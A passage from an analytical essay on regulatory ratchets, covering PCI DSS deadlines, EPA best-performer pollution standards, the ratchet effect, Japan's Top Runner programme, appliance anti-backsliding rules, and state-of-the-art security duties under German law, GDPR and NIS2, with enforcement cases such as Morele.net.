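Private bodies can also set dates. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) covers businesses that store, process or transmit card data. In 2006, Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies founded the council that writes the standard, and they enforce it through the banks that handle merchants' card payments. Outside assessors check the largest merchants, while most small ones fill in a self-assessment questionnaire.

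Version 4.0 came out in March 2022 with 64 new requirements. Thirteen applied as soon as a business moved to the new version. The council labelled the other 51 best practice until 31 March 2025, when they became compulsory. These included passwords of at least 12 characters instead of 7, a second proof of identity for everyone who enters the systems that hold card data, and checks for tampering with online payment pages.

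Three years' notice removes one reason to wait, the fear that a later rule will make today's purchase useless. A shop that bought the new login system in 2022 knew it would satisfy the 2025 rule. But an assessor could not fail a shop for lacking the system before the rule took effect, so a manager with a tight budget could safely leave the work until the last months. In January 2025, two months before the deadline, the council dropped the payment-page checks from the questionnaire for online shops that leave card handling entirely to another company. Those shops instead had to confirm that their sites were not open to script attacks.

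### The average of the best 12%

With fixed dates, the rule-maker has to guess how fast technique will improve. The American rule for toxic air pollutants instead bases its limits on what the cleanest plants already do. From 1970 EPA had to limit each pollutant enough to protect health with "an ample margin of safety", which is very hard for a carcinogen with no known safe dose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026), EPA listed eight pollutants in 20 years and finished standards for seven. In 1990 Congress adopted the current approach, listed 189 pollutants itself and told EPA to proceed industry by industry. The agency has since issued standards for more than 230 categories of source, including refineries and steel mills.

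The strict form of the rule applies to plants that emit at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of several combined. If a category has 30 or more existing plants, the standard must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12% of plants for which EPA has data. If there are fewer than 30, EPA averages the best five, as a report by the EPA's inspector general explains. A new plant must match the best-controlled similar plant. EPA may go beyond these minimums after weighing cost, but it may not use cost to justify going below them, as the federal appeals court in Washington repeated in a decision on brick kilns published by FindLaw.

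Suppose that 50 plants emit a toxic metal. The cleanest 12 per cent, or six plants, emit 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 grams per tonne of product. The average is 4, so the limit is 4 grams per tonne.

| Plants | Before | One category, limit 4 | Ten oldest plants in a category of their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cleanest | 2, 3, 3 | 2, 3, 3 | 2, 3, 3 |
| Next 3 | 4, 5, 7 | 4 each | 3.4 each |
| Next 14 | 10 each | 4 each | 3.4 each |
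| Next 20 | 20 each | 4 each | 3.4 each |
| 10 oldest | 40 each | 4 each | 40 each |
| Average of all 50 | 19.3 | 3.9 | 10.7 |

Two of the six plants whose emissions were used to set the limit don't meet it and have to improve. In practice, EPA sets the limit somewhat above the plain average to allow for normal variation in a plant's emissions.

The last column shows what happens if the owners of the ten oldest plants persuade EPA to treat them as a separate category. With only ten plants, EPA averages the best five, all of which emit 40, so the old plants don't have to do anything unless the agency goes beyond the minimum. The limit for the other 40 plants tightens to 3.4, the average of their best five, but total emissions are almost three times as high as with a single category. The rule for small categories also weakens limits when no category has been split. In an industry of ten plants,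 the best five are half the industry, so the average includes mediocre performers.

Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, names this kind of subdivision in *Racing to the Top* (2013) as one of the main ways industry has weakened American pollution standards. She adds that regulated firms know far more than the agency about what their equipment can do. She still wants to extend the method to chemical products. Her example is a coal-tar sealant for car parks that was killing an endangered salamander in Austin, Texas, while competing sealants were much less toxic, worked as well and cost the same. Under her proposal, the regulator would pick a benchmark from the best products for each use, and the maker of a more toxic product would have to justify it.

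Wagner expects the politics to change. All firms have an interest in keeping a standard low when it excludes only the worst products, but when the best products set it, a maker with a safer recipe gains by telling the regulator about it and about its rivals' defects. This is partly optimistic because, as Wagner herself predicts, firms that expect to lose will lobby harder.

### What eight years of waiting does to a ratchet

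The EPA must review each toxic-air standard at least every eight years and revise it "as necessary", taking into account new practices and control technologies. Scheduled reviews are common elsewhere, including for car-safety star ratings and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Whether such reviews tighten a standard depends largely on what the reviewer is required to do.

In the example, recalculating after all 50 plants had complied would average 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4, giving a new limit of 3.3. Repeating the calculation often enough would bring every plant close to the level of the cleanest without any new invention. The appeals court in Washington held in 2008 and 2013 that the law does not oblige EPA to repeat it. The best 12% therefore set the requirement once, and any later tightening depends on the agency's judgement of what is necessary. EPA has also been slow to make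 that judgement, and in 2017 a federal court found that it had missed the deadline for 20 categories. Wagner reports the same problem with pollution standards generally, many of which still reflect the best technology of the 1970s and 1980s.

She would write the updating into the statute, have a standing expert committee watch the market, and let any firm with a better product petition for a higher benchmark. Makers would get a grace period of about two years. The petition is the most useful of these ideas because it lets a firm that profits from a review start one.

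### When beating the target raises the target

A requirement that rises as performance improves can also discourage improvement. Bhaskar describes the classic case of Soviet planning in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*. A factory that met or exceeded its target received a higher one for the following years, so its manager had a reason to hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Martin Weitzman gave the standard analysis in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (1980).

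Let b be the reward for each unit by which a firm beats its target in a given year. The planner raises the next target by a share λ of the excess, and the firm discounts future money at a yearly rate r. One extra unit of output this year then has these effects:

1. The firm earns b now.
2. Next year's target is higher by λ, so the firm earns λb less that year from the same output.
3. Because the firm now beats that target by less, the following adjustment is smaller. The target stays higher by λ(1 − λ) in the second year, λ(1 − λ)² in the third, and so on.
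4. Discounted to the present, these losses add up to bλ/(r + λ).
5. What remains of the reward is b − bλ/(r + λ), which equals b/(1 + λ/r).

With a reward of $60 a unit, λ = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the firm loses $30 next year, $15 the year after, then $7.50, and so on. Those losses are worth $50 today, so the firm keeps $10, one sixth of the reward, and will not make any improvement that costs more than $10 a unit. A gentler planner, with λ = 0.1, would leave the firm half the reward. A firm that cares more about the present, with r = 0.5, would keep half even at λ = 0.5.

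American law contains a clause that resembles Weitzman's planner. When plants achieve more than EPA's standards for new sources require, the agency must consider those results in its next revision, according to the text on govinfo, the federal government's document site. This is sensible, because a regulator that ignored such results would leave the standard where it was. The clause does not obviously discourage much effort, because plants earn no bonus for beating these limits (b is zero) and so have none to lose when the standard tightens. The effect is serious for firms that do gain from being better, such as Firm B in the earlier example.

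### Why a large field helps

If each year's target is the average of the previous year's 12 best plants, a plant among the 12 that improves by one unit raises the next target by only a twelfth of a unit. At a discount rate of 10%, it keeps about 92% of the reward for improving. It would keep 82% if the average covered five plants, and 9% if the target were simply its own last result. A plant outside the leading group keeps the whole reward, because its performance does not affect the target.

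Even when a target copies the single best firm, and one firm therefore sets it alone, that firm usually has little to gain by holding back. Suppose the leader scores 10 and the runner-up 9.5. If the leader holds back to 9, the target falls only to 9.5, and the leader has lost first place to lower it by half a point. In a large field, some rival is nearly always close behind. A higher target may even be good for the leader's business, because the leader already meets it while competitors must spend money to catch up.

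Congress softened the effect further in the toxic-air rule. The U.S. Code excludes from the average any plant that has only recently reached the lowest achievable emission rate, the strict level that applies to new plants in areas with dirty air. "Recently" means within 18 months before EPA proposes the standard or 30 months before it issues it, whichever is later. If the plant at 2 grams in the example had reached that level only last year, the limit would be the average of the best six of the remaining 49, which is 5.3 grams instead of 4. An owner can therefore install the best equipment without immediately tightening the limit, but the limit is weaker for as long as the newest technique is excluded.

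Standards that copy the best performer depend on rivals competing, but they also give a small group of makers one more reason to collude. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the four largest American car makers and their trade association of having conspired since the 1950s to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The three had agreed on the size of the tanks for the fluid that cleans diesel exhaust, and each had assured the others that it would not clean better than the law required, which turned the legal minimum into a ceiling.

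Most empirical evidence on the strength of the ratchet effect comes from studies of pay. In experiments reported in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011), people held back substantially when they expected higher output to bring higher demands or lower pay. Competition in the labour market nearly eliminated this, whether conditions favoured firms or workers. The result supports the argument about large fields only indirectly, because it concerns competition for workers rather than targets set by rival firms. *The Ratchet Effect* (2024), by Michal Matějka and colleagues, used nine annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019. Targets rose after a good year, yet managers found the next target easier. This pattern was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible. Firms apparently let successful managers keep part of their gains, and a regulator could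 do the same by raising a standard by less than the full improvement.

### Japan's Top Runner programme

Under Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in 1999, the government sets an efficiency target for each class of product by taking the most efficient model on the market and allowing for expected technical progress. All makers must meet the target about three to ten years later. Each maker's compliance is averaged across the products it sells, so it can keep a less efficient model if it sells enough better ones. The programme started with about a dozen kinds of product and later covered around 30.

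Makers report their own figures. The ministry can publish the name of a company that misses the target and eventually order it to improve, but the fine is tiny, and reputation does most of the work. A label shows buyers by what percentage a product beats or misses the target, which gives a maker a reason to go beyond it. The ministry's figures for the first targets, in percentage improvement in efficiency, look good:

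| Product | Period | Expected | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerators | 1998–2004 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Televisions | 1997–2003 | 16.4% | 25.7% |
| Video recorders | 1997–2003 | 58.7% | 73.6% |
| Air conditioners | 1997–2004 | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| Petrol cars | 1995–2005 (target for 2010) | 22.8% | 22.8% |

A result that far exceeds the target can mean that the programme pushed makers to improve their products, or that officials set an easy target. The table can't be used to tell which, because nobody knows how fast the products would have improved without the programme. The refrigerator figure also needs caution, because refrigerators used far more electricity in kitchens than their catalogue figures showed, which led Japan to change the test in 2006.

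Officials also have to decide which products may count as the best. They left out hybrids, then a small part of the market, when they set the 2015 targets for cars. This made the targets easier to meet for firms without hybrid technology and reduced the reward for firms that had developed it.

Japan set a separate fuel-economy target for each weight class of car, with easier targets for heavier cars, so a maker could comply by adding weight. The economists Koichiro Ito and James Sallee found in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018) that Japanese models clustered just above the weights at which the target dropped. They estimate that makers had increased the weight of about 10% of vehicles, by 110 kilograms on average. The added weight made the cars less efficient and more dangerous to anyone they hit. The extra category for old plants had the same weakness, except that a car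 maker could move its product into the easier class by itself.

### Scrubbers and old power stations

Scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the smoke of coal-fired power stations, provide a clear test of whether a fixed requirement caps innovation. From the late 1970s, new American stations had to remove up to 90% of the gas and gained nothing by removing 95%. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act introduced tradable permits, one for each ton emitted, so each further ton removed meant one less permit to buy or one more to sell. A station that would emit 100,000 tons a year without a scrubber emits 10,000 with 90% removal and 5,000 with 95%. At $150 a permit, the better scrubber is worth $750,000 a year.

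Popp (2003), in *Pollution control innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, linked scrubber patents to data on individual plants. Inventors filed more patents before 1990 than after, so the older rule, which fixed the removal requirement at 90%, did not stop innovation. But the earlier patents made scrubbers cheaper to run without removing more sulphur, while those after 1990 raised the share removed. Under the fixed requirement, firms competed to reach 90% at the lowest cost. Patent counts are a rough measure, and the 1990 law also reduced demand for scrubbers by letting stations comply by burning coal with less sulphur. Neither point easily explains why inventions shifted from cutting running costs to removing more sulphur.

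The scrubber rule did not apply to old power stations. Congress had assumed in 1970 that they would close and that clean ones would replace them. A 1978 court decision published by the Environmental Law Reporter (1978) noted that the limits on new sources were likely to be stricter than those the states placed on existing ones. An owner could avoid the expensive rule by keeping an old boiler running. Economists who studied American utilities in the 1970s and early 1980s found that this difference led the utilities to keep older equipment, but found no clear effect on total emissions.

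The exemption created a second problem. It ended when an owner substantially modified a plant, so an owner who improved an old boiler risked having to meet the rules for a new one. James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram's *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (2012) compared coal plants after EPA began suing over such modifications in 1999. It found that plants facing a greater threat of enforcement invested less, with no detectable change in their emissions. A ratchet that applies only to new equipment slows its adoption and may also discourage repairs to old equipment. The toxic-air rule avoids the worst of these effects because it also covers existing plants.

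### A ban on weakening

American law on household appliances has the firmest protection against backsliding. The Department of Energy sets minimum efficiency standards for refrigerators, boilers, air conditioners and many other products. Each standard must bring the largest improvement that is technically feasible and economically justified, and since 2007 the department has had to review each one at least every six years. A 1987 clause forbids it to amend a standard to let a product use more energy.

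The clause was first seriously tested under President George W. Bush. The Clinton administration had finished a rule requiring central air conditioners to become 30% more efficient, and the department published it on 22 January 2001, two days after Bush took office. The new administration lowered the requirement to 20%. In 2004 a federal appeals court restored the 30% requirement, ruling that the ban on weakening a standard had taken effect when the department published the first rule, years before any maker had to comply.

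Officials have since tried to get around the clause by changing definitions. In 1992 Congress limited shower heads to 2.5 gallons a minute. In 2020 the department decided that each nozzle on a fixture was a separate shower head, so a fixture with three nozzles could use 7.5 gallons a minute. It also put dishwashers that finish within an hour into a new class with no efficiency limit. The Biden administration reversed both decisions, and in 2025 President Trump ordered the department to repeal the Biden-era definition of a shower head.

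A ban on weakening standards has a drawback even when it works. Officials who know they can never loosen a standard that proves too strict have a reason to set a cautious one, just as a factory manager has a reason to hold back output if a good year will count against him. The ban also does not update old standards. The department has missed many of its six-year deadlines, and until it acts, the law requires only the old standard.

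### What governments loosened in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration and its allies in Congress loosened every kind of American ratchet, and the EU loosened one of its own. The methods depended on how each ratchet was protected.

The statute still bases toxic air standards on the best-performing 12% of sources, but the standards are easier to change than the formula. In April 2025 President Trump used an exemption clause to give dozens of coal plants two more years to meet EPA's tightened 2024 rule on mercury and other metals. Two months later EPA proposed to repeal the tightening and return to the 2012 limits. The Congressional Research Service reports that EPA repealed its mercury rule in 2026 and that the Senate refused to take up a resolution against the repeal.

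In 2025 Congress also removed a rule for large emitters of certain persistent pollutants. Under that rule, a plant that cut its emissions below the 10-ton threshold still had to meet the strict standard. Without it, the plant can move to the looser rules for small sources, so it has a reason to cut to just under 10 tons but no reason to go further.

The ban on weakening appliance standards binds the department but not Congress. In May 2025 Trump signed resolutions that struck down recent rules on commercial refrigerators, walk-in coolers and tankless gas water heaters. Congress passed them under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets it cancel new regulations by simple majority. The Act also bars agencies from issuing a substantially similar rule unless Congress authorises one, so it can work as a ratchet towards weaker standards. Also in May 2025, the department announced 47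 proposals to loosen or withdraw rules, many of them appliance standards. Opponents argue that the 1987 ban prohibits much of this.

In July 2025, Congress used a tax and spending law to reduce the penalty for missing fuel economy standards to zero, but left the standards in place. In December, the transport regulator proposed an average of about 34.5 miles per gallon for 2031 models instead of about 50. In February 2026, EPA repealed all its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles, saying the Clean Air Act gave it no power to set them.

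After its 95-gram target for cars, the EU set further cuts of 15% from 2025, 55% from 2030 and 100% from 2035. In 2025 legislators let carmakers meet the 2025 target on average over 2025 to 2027, so that a poor first year would not necessarily lead to a fine. That December the European Commission proposed lowering the 2035 cut to 90%, with carmakers compensating for the rest through measures such as using low-carbon European steel. This was a much smaller retreat than the American one, because the Commission kept a schedule and a fine. But like the American delays of the 1970s, it came just as the targets began to cost carmakers money.

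A deadline in a statute therefore lasts only as long as a legislative majority supports it, and a formula or a ban on weakening can restrain an agency but not the legislature. PCI DSS kept its March 2025 deadline, apart from the concession to small shops, perhaps because the card companies that wrote it bear much of the cost of fraud and did not face an election. The drawback is that the public has no vote on the standard.

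Loosening a ratchet also hurts the firms that took it seriously. Volvo, which expected to meet the EU's 2025 target, objected to changing it at the last moment. Tesla earned $2.76 billion in 2024 from selling regulatory credits to other makers, and it loses part of that income when those makers face no penalty for missing a target. Suppose a new engine costs $100 million to develop and brings in $150 million if a stricter limit arrives on time, but nothing if the government drops the limit. The investment is profitable only if the chance of the limit surviving is above two thirds. Once a government has dropped one limit, makers have less reason to expect the next one to survive, so they are less likely to develop the engine. This is the converse of Gerard and Lave's point about credibility.

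## The legal duty to follow the state of the art, 1978 to 2026

A legal duty to follow the state of the art should become stricter whenever engineers find something better, without relying on a schedule that can be postponed or a formula that has to be amended. But someone has to decide what the state of the art is on a given day, and firms often learn the answer only after something has gone wrong.

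### The Kalkar reactor

Much of the legal thinking about the phrase "state of the art" comes from a German dispute over a nuclear reactor that never went into operation. In December 1972 the authorities granted a first construction permit for a fast breeder, a reactor that produces plutonium as it runs, at Kalkar in North Rhine-Westphalia. A farmer who owned land within a mile of the site sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The state's higher administrative court doubted that this was enough for such a dangerous technology. It thought parliament should have set more specific criteria for fast breeders, and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

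In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the open wording. It held that parliament must take the basic decisions that affect citizens' fundamental rights, and had done so by permitting nuclear power and setting up a licensing procedure. Parliament did not have to supply the technical detail. Knowledge about technical safety keeps changing, and an undefined term leaves it to the licensing authority and, if somebody sues, the courts to keep up. The judges thought that the authority was better equipped for this than parliament, and that a rigid rule, if anyone could write one, would be a step backwards for safety. In their view, the open term gave citizens a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights", and they accepted some legal uncertainty because the alternatives were unworkable rules or no rules.

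The judges also accepted that no licence can exclude every accident. The probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and the worse the potential harm, the lower it must be.

This argument depends heavily on licensing. In nuclear law, an authority judges the precautions before the reactor starts. Most of the data protection and cyber security laws that later borrowed the phrase have no such step. Each firm first judges its own precautions, and a regulator reviews only some of those judgements, often after a breach.

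### Three levels and one login

The judgment contrasted three phrases that German laws use, and lawyers have since ranked them by strictness. KAN's *Standardization and the state of the art*, an article from the German commission that represents workplace safety in standard-setting, explains how courts and ministries now define them. The table applies each phrase to the login that staff use to reach a customer database from home. The login shown for each level is only illustrative.

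| Phrase in the law | What it refers to | The login in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | Methods that have worked in the field and that most practitioners accept | A password plus a one-time code from a phone app |
| State of the art | Advanced methods that have worked in comparable cases, even if most firms do not use them yet | A hardware key that does not work on a fake website |
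| State of science and technology | Whatever precaution the latest research shows to be necessary | A key that would also withstand a quantum computer, if research showed that attackers could soon forge today's keys |

The lowest duty requires a firm to do what most practitioners accept. A court can find that out by asking them, but the Kalkar judges noted that such a test lags behind developing technology. The middle duty requires a firm to look for better methods that already work elsewhere, without waiting for most practitioners to accept them. Courts find it harder to establish whether a firm looked far enough.

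KAN describes the highest level as what is technically feasible at present. The full German judgment is stricter, because it requires the authority to refuse the licence if engineers cannot yet build a precaution that is scientifically necessary. For the database, this would mean closing remote access until somebody sold a suitable key.

In Germany, "state of the art" is the middle level of legal strictness, though English readers can easily mistake it for the highest. Other laws place it at a different level, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has its own definition. A measure's level also changes as it becomes more widely used. For an ordinary shop, a second login factor, such as a code or a key in addition to the password, was once an advanced precaution and is now close to the minimum that regulators expect.

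### When following a standard is enough

Few firms want to work out for themselves what counts as advanced, and EU product law lets them avoid most of that work through the presumption of conformity. Legislators write general safety requirements, for example that a metal press must protect its operator's hands. At the European Commission's request, a European standards body then writes a harmonised standard, which sets out in detail how to meet them. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a maker who follows it meets the requirements it covers. A maker may use another method but must then show that it is good enough.

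The presumption of conformity attracts makers to the standard even when they know of something better, because they would have to demonstrate that the better method complies. Under the Commission's guide to EU product rules, which KAN quotes, harmonised standards are assumed to reflect the "generally acknowledgeable state of the art", and a standard that no longer does so must lose its presumption. That wording is closer to Germany's lowest level than to its middle one. Someone also has to notice that a standard is out of date and object to it, and until the Commission acts, the standard still protects makers who follow it.

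The Commission's separate guide to the Machinery Directive sets a stricter test. A technical solution corresponds to the state of the art if it uses the most effective means generally available on the market at a reasonable cost, given the price of that kind of machine and the seriousness of the possible harm. Makers do not have to use anything still in development. KAN concludes that they must adopt a more effective solution as soon as it becomes available at reasonable cost. A maker's duty therefore changes with the market, while its legal protection changes only when the standard is revised, and busy designers probably focus more on the protection.

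German civil courts give written standards less protection. In 1987 the Federal Court of Justice said that standards are not legislation and that people may question them in light of newer techniques. A year later it accepted the standards of DIN, the national standards body, as particularly good evidence of what the trade thinks safety requires. In 1998, in a dispute over sound insulation, it held that a DIN standard may reflect accepted practice or lag behind it, so a builder who meets the standard can still have done defective work. Judge Hand took the same view of an industry's unwritten custom in *The T.J. Hooper*. But the German rule holds builders only to the lowest of the three levels, because the court compares the standard with what the trade now accepts, not with what the best builders do.

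KAN explains that standards lag behind the state of the art because their content is fixed on the day of publication, while the state of the art keeps advancing. DIN's rules require a standard to be revised once it no longer corresponds to the state of the art. KAN also tells committee members not to settle for the lowest common denominator when they disagree, which suggests that they are sometimes tempted to do so.

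### What Article 32 requires

The best-known state-of-the-art duty today is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU, and the British text, *Article 32 Security of processing*, begins with the same sentence as the EU's. It applies to "controllers", the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data, and "processors", which handle data for them. Both must take "appropriate" measures to ensure a level of security "appropriate to the risk". They must take into account the state of the art, the costs of implementation, the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of the risk to people.

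Article 32 requires organisations to consider the state of the art, along with cost and risk, but not to meet it. A village choir with a list of members' email addresses can consider hardware keys, decide that a good password and a one-time code are enough, and comply. A clinic that puts patient records online probably could not justify the same choice. Article 32 also does not say how far cost may outweigh risk, which leaves the balance to the organisation and then to the regulator. The British workplace test is stricter, because it requires a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

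The phrase "state of the art" can even limit what the law demands. *An Economic Analysis of Appropriateness under Article 32 GDPR* (Selzer, Woods and Böhme, 2021) draws on legal commentaries to define it as measures that rest on proven knowledge, are technically advanced, and are mature and available, though not necessarily established in practice. That is close to the middle German level. Under this definition, a firm may leave out an experimental defence, even a promising one, without breaking the law.

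Two other parts of the article affect whether standards become ceilings. The article requires, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing and evaluating whether the measures work, so a firm cannot simply buy a system and never check it again. Under the European text, adherence to an approved code of conduct or certification scheme counts as "an element by which to demonstrate compliance", which is much weaker than a presumption of conformity. Since August 2025 the British text has instead used the phrase "a means of demonstrating". The change may be minor, but a firm could argue that "a means", unlike "an element", can be sufficient on its own.

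### NIS2 and the German duty for critical infrastructure

The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 covers the cyber security of energy suppliers, hospitals, transport companies and many other organisations. Its Article 21 also uses "taking into account", but it adds relevant European and international standards to the factors and lists ten kinds of measure as a minimum. Germany had already imposed a different duty in 2015 on operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and waterworks.

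| | GDPR, Article 32 | NIS2, Article 21 | German duty of 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the art | A factor to take into account | A factor to take into account | Operators "should comply" with it |
| Cost | Another factor | Another factor, with the firm's size and exposure to risk | A reason to do less only if the effort is out of proportion to the consequences of a failure |
| Named measures | Four examples, "as appropriate" | Ten compulsory areas, including backups, supplier security and, where appropriate, multi-factor login | None at first |
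| Routine proof | None | Left largely to national authorities | An audit or similar proof every two years |

In German statutes, "should" (*soll*) is binding unless there are special reasons for an exception. An operator who falls short of the state of the art therefore has to explain why, while a firm under Article 32 only has to show that it weighed the state of the art properly. Of the three texts, the German one comes closest to a duty to follow the state of the art. When Germany implemented NIS2 in December 2025, it kept this wording and extended it to thousands more companies. NIS2 itself is closer to a checklist. Its ten areas help an inspector, who can ask for the backup plan, but a manager may read them as the whole duty.

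The German law of 2015 also created a risk that a standard would become a ceiling. Operators in an industry may write a common security standard and ask the Federal Office for Information Security to confirm that it is suitable. A waterworks that follows the confirmed standard can expect its audit to go well. The operators know their industry better than the officials do, which makes the standard practical, but they also have to pay for whatever it requires.

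### Morele.net and the problem of expertise

In 2018 hackers stole data on about 2.2 million customers of Morele.net, a Polish online retailer, including the loan applications of some 35,000 people. The company found out when customers reported text messages that led to a fake payment page. It refused to pay a ransom, and the thieves sold the data. In September 2019 the Polish data protection authority, UODO, fined the company about PLN 2.8 million (€660,000), the authority's highest fine until then.

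The GDPR does not list state-of-the-art measures, so UODO treated standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) as a reliable benchmark, according to an article by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It also used guidance from the EU's cyber security agency ENISA, the American standards institute NIST and OWASP, a non-profit that lists the most common security flaws in web applications. ENISA and OWASP strongly recommended a second login factor for systems that process personal data, but Morele.net introduced one only after the theft. It had also failed to notice unusual network traffic for four months.

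The Supreme Administrative Court overturned the fine in February 2023. According to UODO's *The President of the Personal Data Protection Office again fined Morele.net company* (2024), the court did not reject all the findings, but it wanted UODO to show that it had the knowledge to judge the company's security, either by appointing an expert or by writing an analysis that the company could challenge. UODO's president publicly protested that the ruling undermined the authority's independence and the competence of its staff.

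UODO then had its own employees write the analysis. They found that the company had left some data unencrypted, had no second login factor and had never analysed the risk of letting people log in from a public network. Morele.net asked UODO to exclude the employees as biased. UODO refused, saying the same objection would disqualify all its staff. In January 2024 it imposed a new fine of PLN 3.8 million, about 35% more than the first.

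A Warsaw court upheld that fine in September 2024 and accepted that the employees knew enough. In *Morele.net Comments on UODO Communication*, the company announced that it would appeal again, partly because the fine had risen although the facts had not changed. It also says in *Morele.net’s Statement Regarding the UODO Communication* that its measures matched market practice at the time. The tug owner made the same argument in 1932, and the Polish regulator gave it no more weight than Judge Hand did.

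The objection about bias is reasonable, since the authority seeking the fine also supplies the expert evidence for it. But hiring an outside expert for every case would be slow, and regulators would take on fewer cases. Either way, the 2023 ruling gave UODO a reason to prefer accusations that are easy to document. An authority can cite a published guideline against a shop that lacked a second login factor, but it is much harder to show that a shop with decent defences should have had the newest kind of intrusion detection.

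### Who must prove what

The EU's highest court addressed the question of proof in December 2023, in case C-340/21. Hackers had published data that the Bulgarian tax agency held on millions of people, and one of those people claimed compensation for her fear that somebody would misuse her data. *A Closer Look at the GDPR’s Security Requirements* (2024), a case note, calls the decision the first judgment to deal specifically with the GDPR's security rules.

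The Court of Justice of the European Union held that judges must examine security measures concretely and cannot infer from a breach alone that they were inadequate. But the controller, not the victim, bears the burden of proof on whether the measures were appropriate. Mondaq's *Liability for data breaches and the recognition of non material damage* adds that an expert's report is neither always necessary nor always sufficient, and that national courts set their own rules of evidence. The EU ruling fits awkwardly with the Polish ruling of the same year, although the Polish case concerned a regulator's fine and the EU case concerned compensation.

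The burden of proof gives firms a reason to keep records. A company that noted in 2024 why it chose one-time codes over hardware keys can show those notes to a court in 2027, while a company with better security and no notes may have trouble. Ideally, having to prove its case makes a firm think about alternatives. It can also lead a firm to write a file only to justify a choice it has already made, like the one Haddon-Cave found in his review of the Nimrod aircraft.

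### Basics or the best?

The decisions so far on the duty to follow the state of the art mostly concern firms that lacked ordinary precautions, though the duty suggests that a firm might be punished for trailing the leaders.

*Data Security on the Ground* (Marjanov, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2023) provides the most systematic evidence. By August 2021 regulators had imposed more than 800 fines under the GDPR, about 200 of them for poor security. The researchers chose 50 of the security cases, from 19 EU countries and Britain, and tagged each for features such as whether the threat came from inside, whether anyone meant harm and whether the data were sensitive. A program then grouped cases that differed on few tags. It put a Swedish hospital that let staff open almost any patient's record in the same group as a Norwegian public body, because the cases differed only in that the Norwegian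 one also involved a technical mistake. A German company attacked deliberately from outside differed from the Norwegian body on six tags and went into another group.

Four groups emerged:

- In seven cases nobody had stolen or lost any data. Most concerned public bodies with sensitive records that too many employees could open.
- Twelve cases, often at small businesses, came from simple mistakes, such as mass emails that revealed every address or envelopes of staff data abandoned on an industrial estate.
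- Eighteen were a mixed group of accidental leaks. Regulators asked these organisations for encryption, firewalls, regular updates and multi-factor login.
- Eight involved deliberate attacks. One German chat platform had stored its users' passwords as plain text.

In the remaining five cases the regulator found the security sufficient. The study does not separate firms that lacked basic security from those that trailed the best, but nearly all the remedies are standard textbook measures. The sample is small, the researchers worked mostly from machine translations, and they warn that regulators may choose which cases to pursue. They also interpret the fines for low-risk data as a sign that even modest processing needs strong, state-of-the-art protection, but the remedies do not fully support that conclusion.

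Britain's fines of 2025 look similar. In March the Information Commissioner's Office fined Advanced, which supplies software to the National Health Service, £3.07 million. Hackers had entered its systems in 2022 through a customer account without a second login factor and taken data on 79,404 people, including instructions for entering the homes of 890 people receiving care at home. Advanced had the second factor on many of its systems but not all. In October the office fined the outsourcing group Capita £14 million over the theft of data on 6.6 million people. Capita's monitoring had raised an alert within about ten minutes, but staff took 58 hours to isolate the infected device, against a target of one hour. The office also fined the law firm DPP Law and the genetic testing company 23andMe that year, after attackers got into accounts that a second factor would have protected.

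Poland's Virgin Mobile case also concerned regular testing. After a leak affecting over 114,000 customers, UODO fined the company for failing to test its security regularly, and the fine was eventually set at PLN 1.6 million. The Supreme Administrative Court upheld this in May 2026. UODO's *The controller should regularly assess and test the security measures in place* (2026) reports that the court agreed the infringement lasted from the day the GDPR took effect until the day the company obtained a certificate in July 2020. A security manager could reasonably conclude that a company stops breaking the law by getting certified.

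This evidence is biased, because regulators mostly see firms that have had a breach, and firms without basic precautions have more breaches. The fines therefore show little about how regulators would treat a well-run firm that ignored a better method, though they suggest it would face little risk. But the precautions that regulators treat as basic have become stricter. In 2019 UODO had to argue from guidelines that an online shop needed a second login factor, and in 2025 the British regulator fined a supplier because some of its accounts lacked one. So the duty does tighten in practice, some years behind the leading firms.

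### What the duty costs and what a breach of it costs

Selzer and colleagues also asked what state-of-the-art measures cost for three requirements: keeping personal data in emails confidential, making sure employees know the data protection rules, and controlling physical access to data. They interviewed 27 organisations about prices and working time. For an organisation with ten employees and low-risk data, the measures cost about €14,200 once and €2,000 a year. For one with 5,000 employees and high-risk data, they cost about €2.5 million once and €2.6 million a year.

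The yearly cost for high-risk data was between €7,800 and €20,100 per employee in the smallest organisations and €516 in the largest, because costs such as training a data protection officer hardly depend on the number of staff. If the law ignored cost, a two-doctor practice might have to close or stop keeping electronic records.

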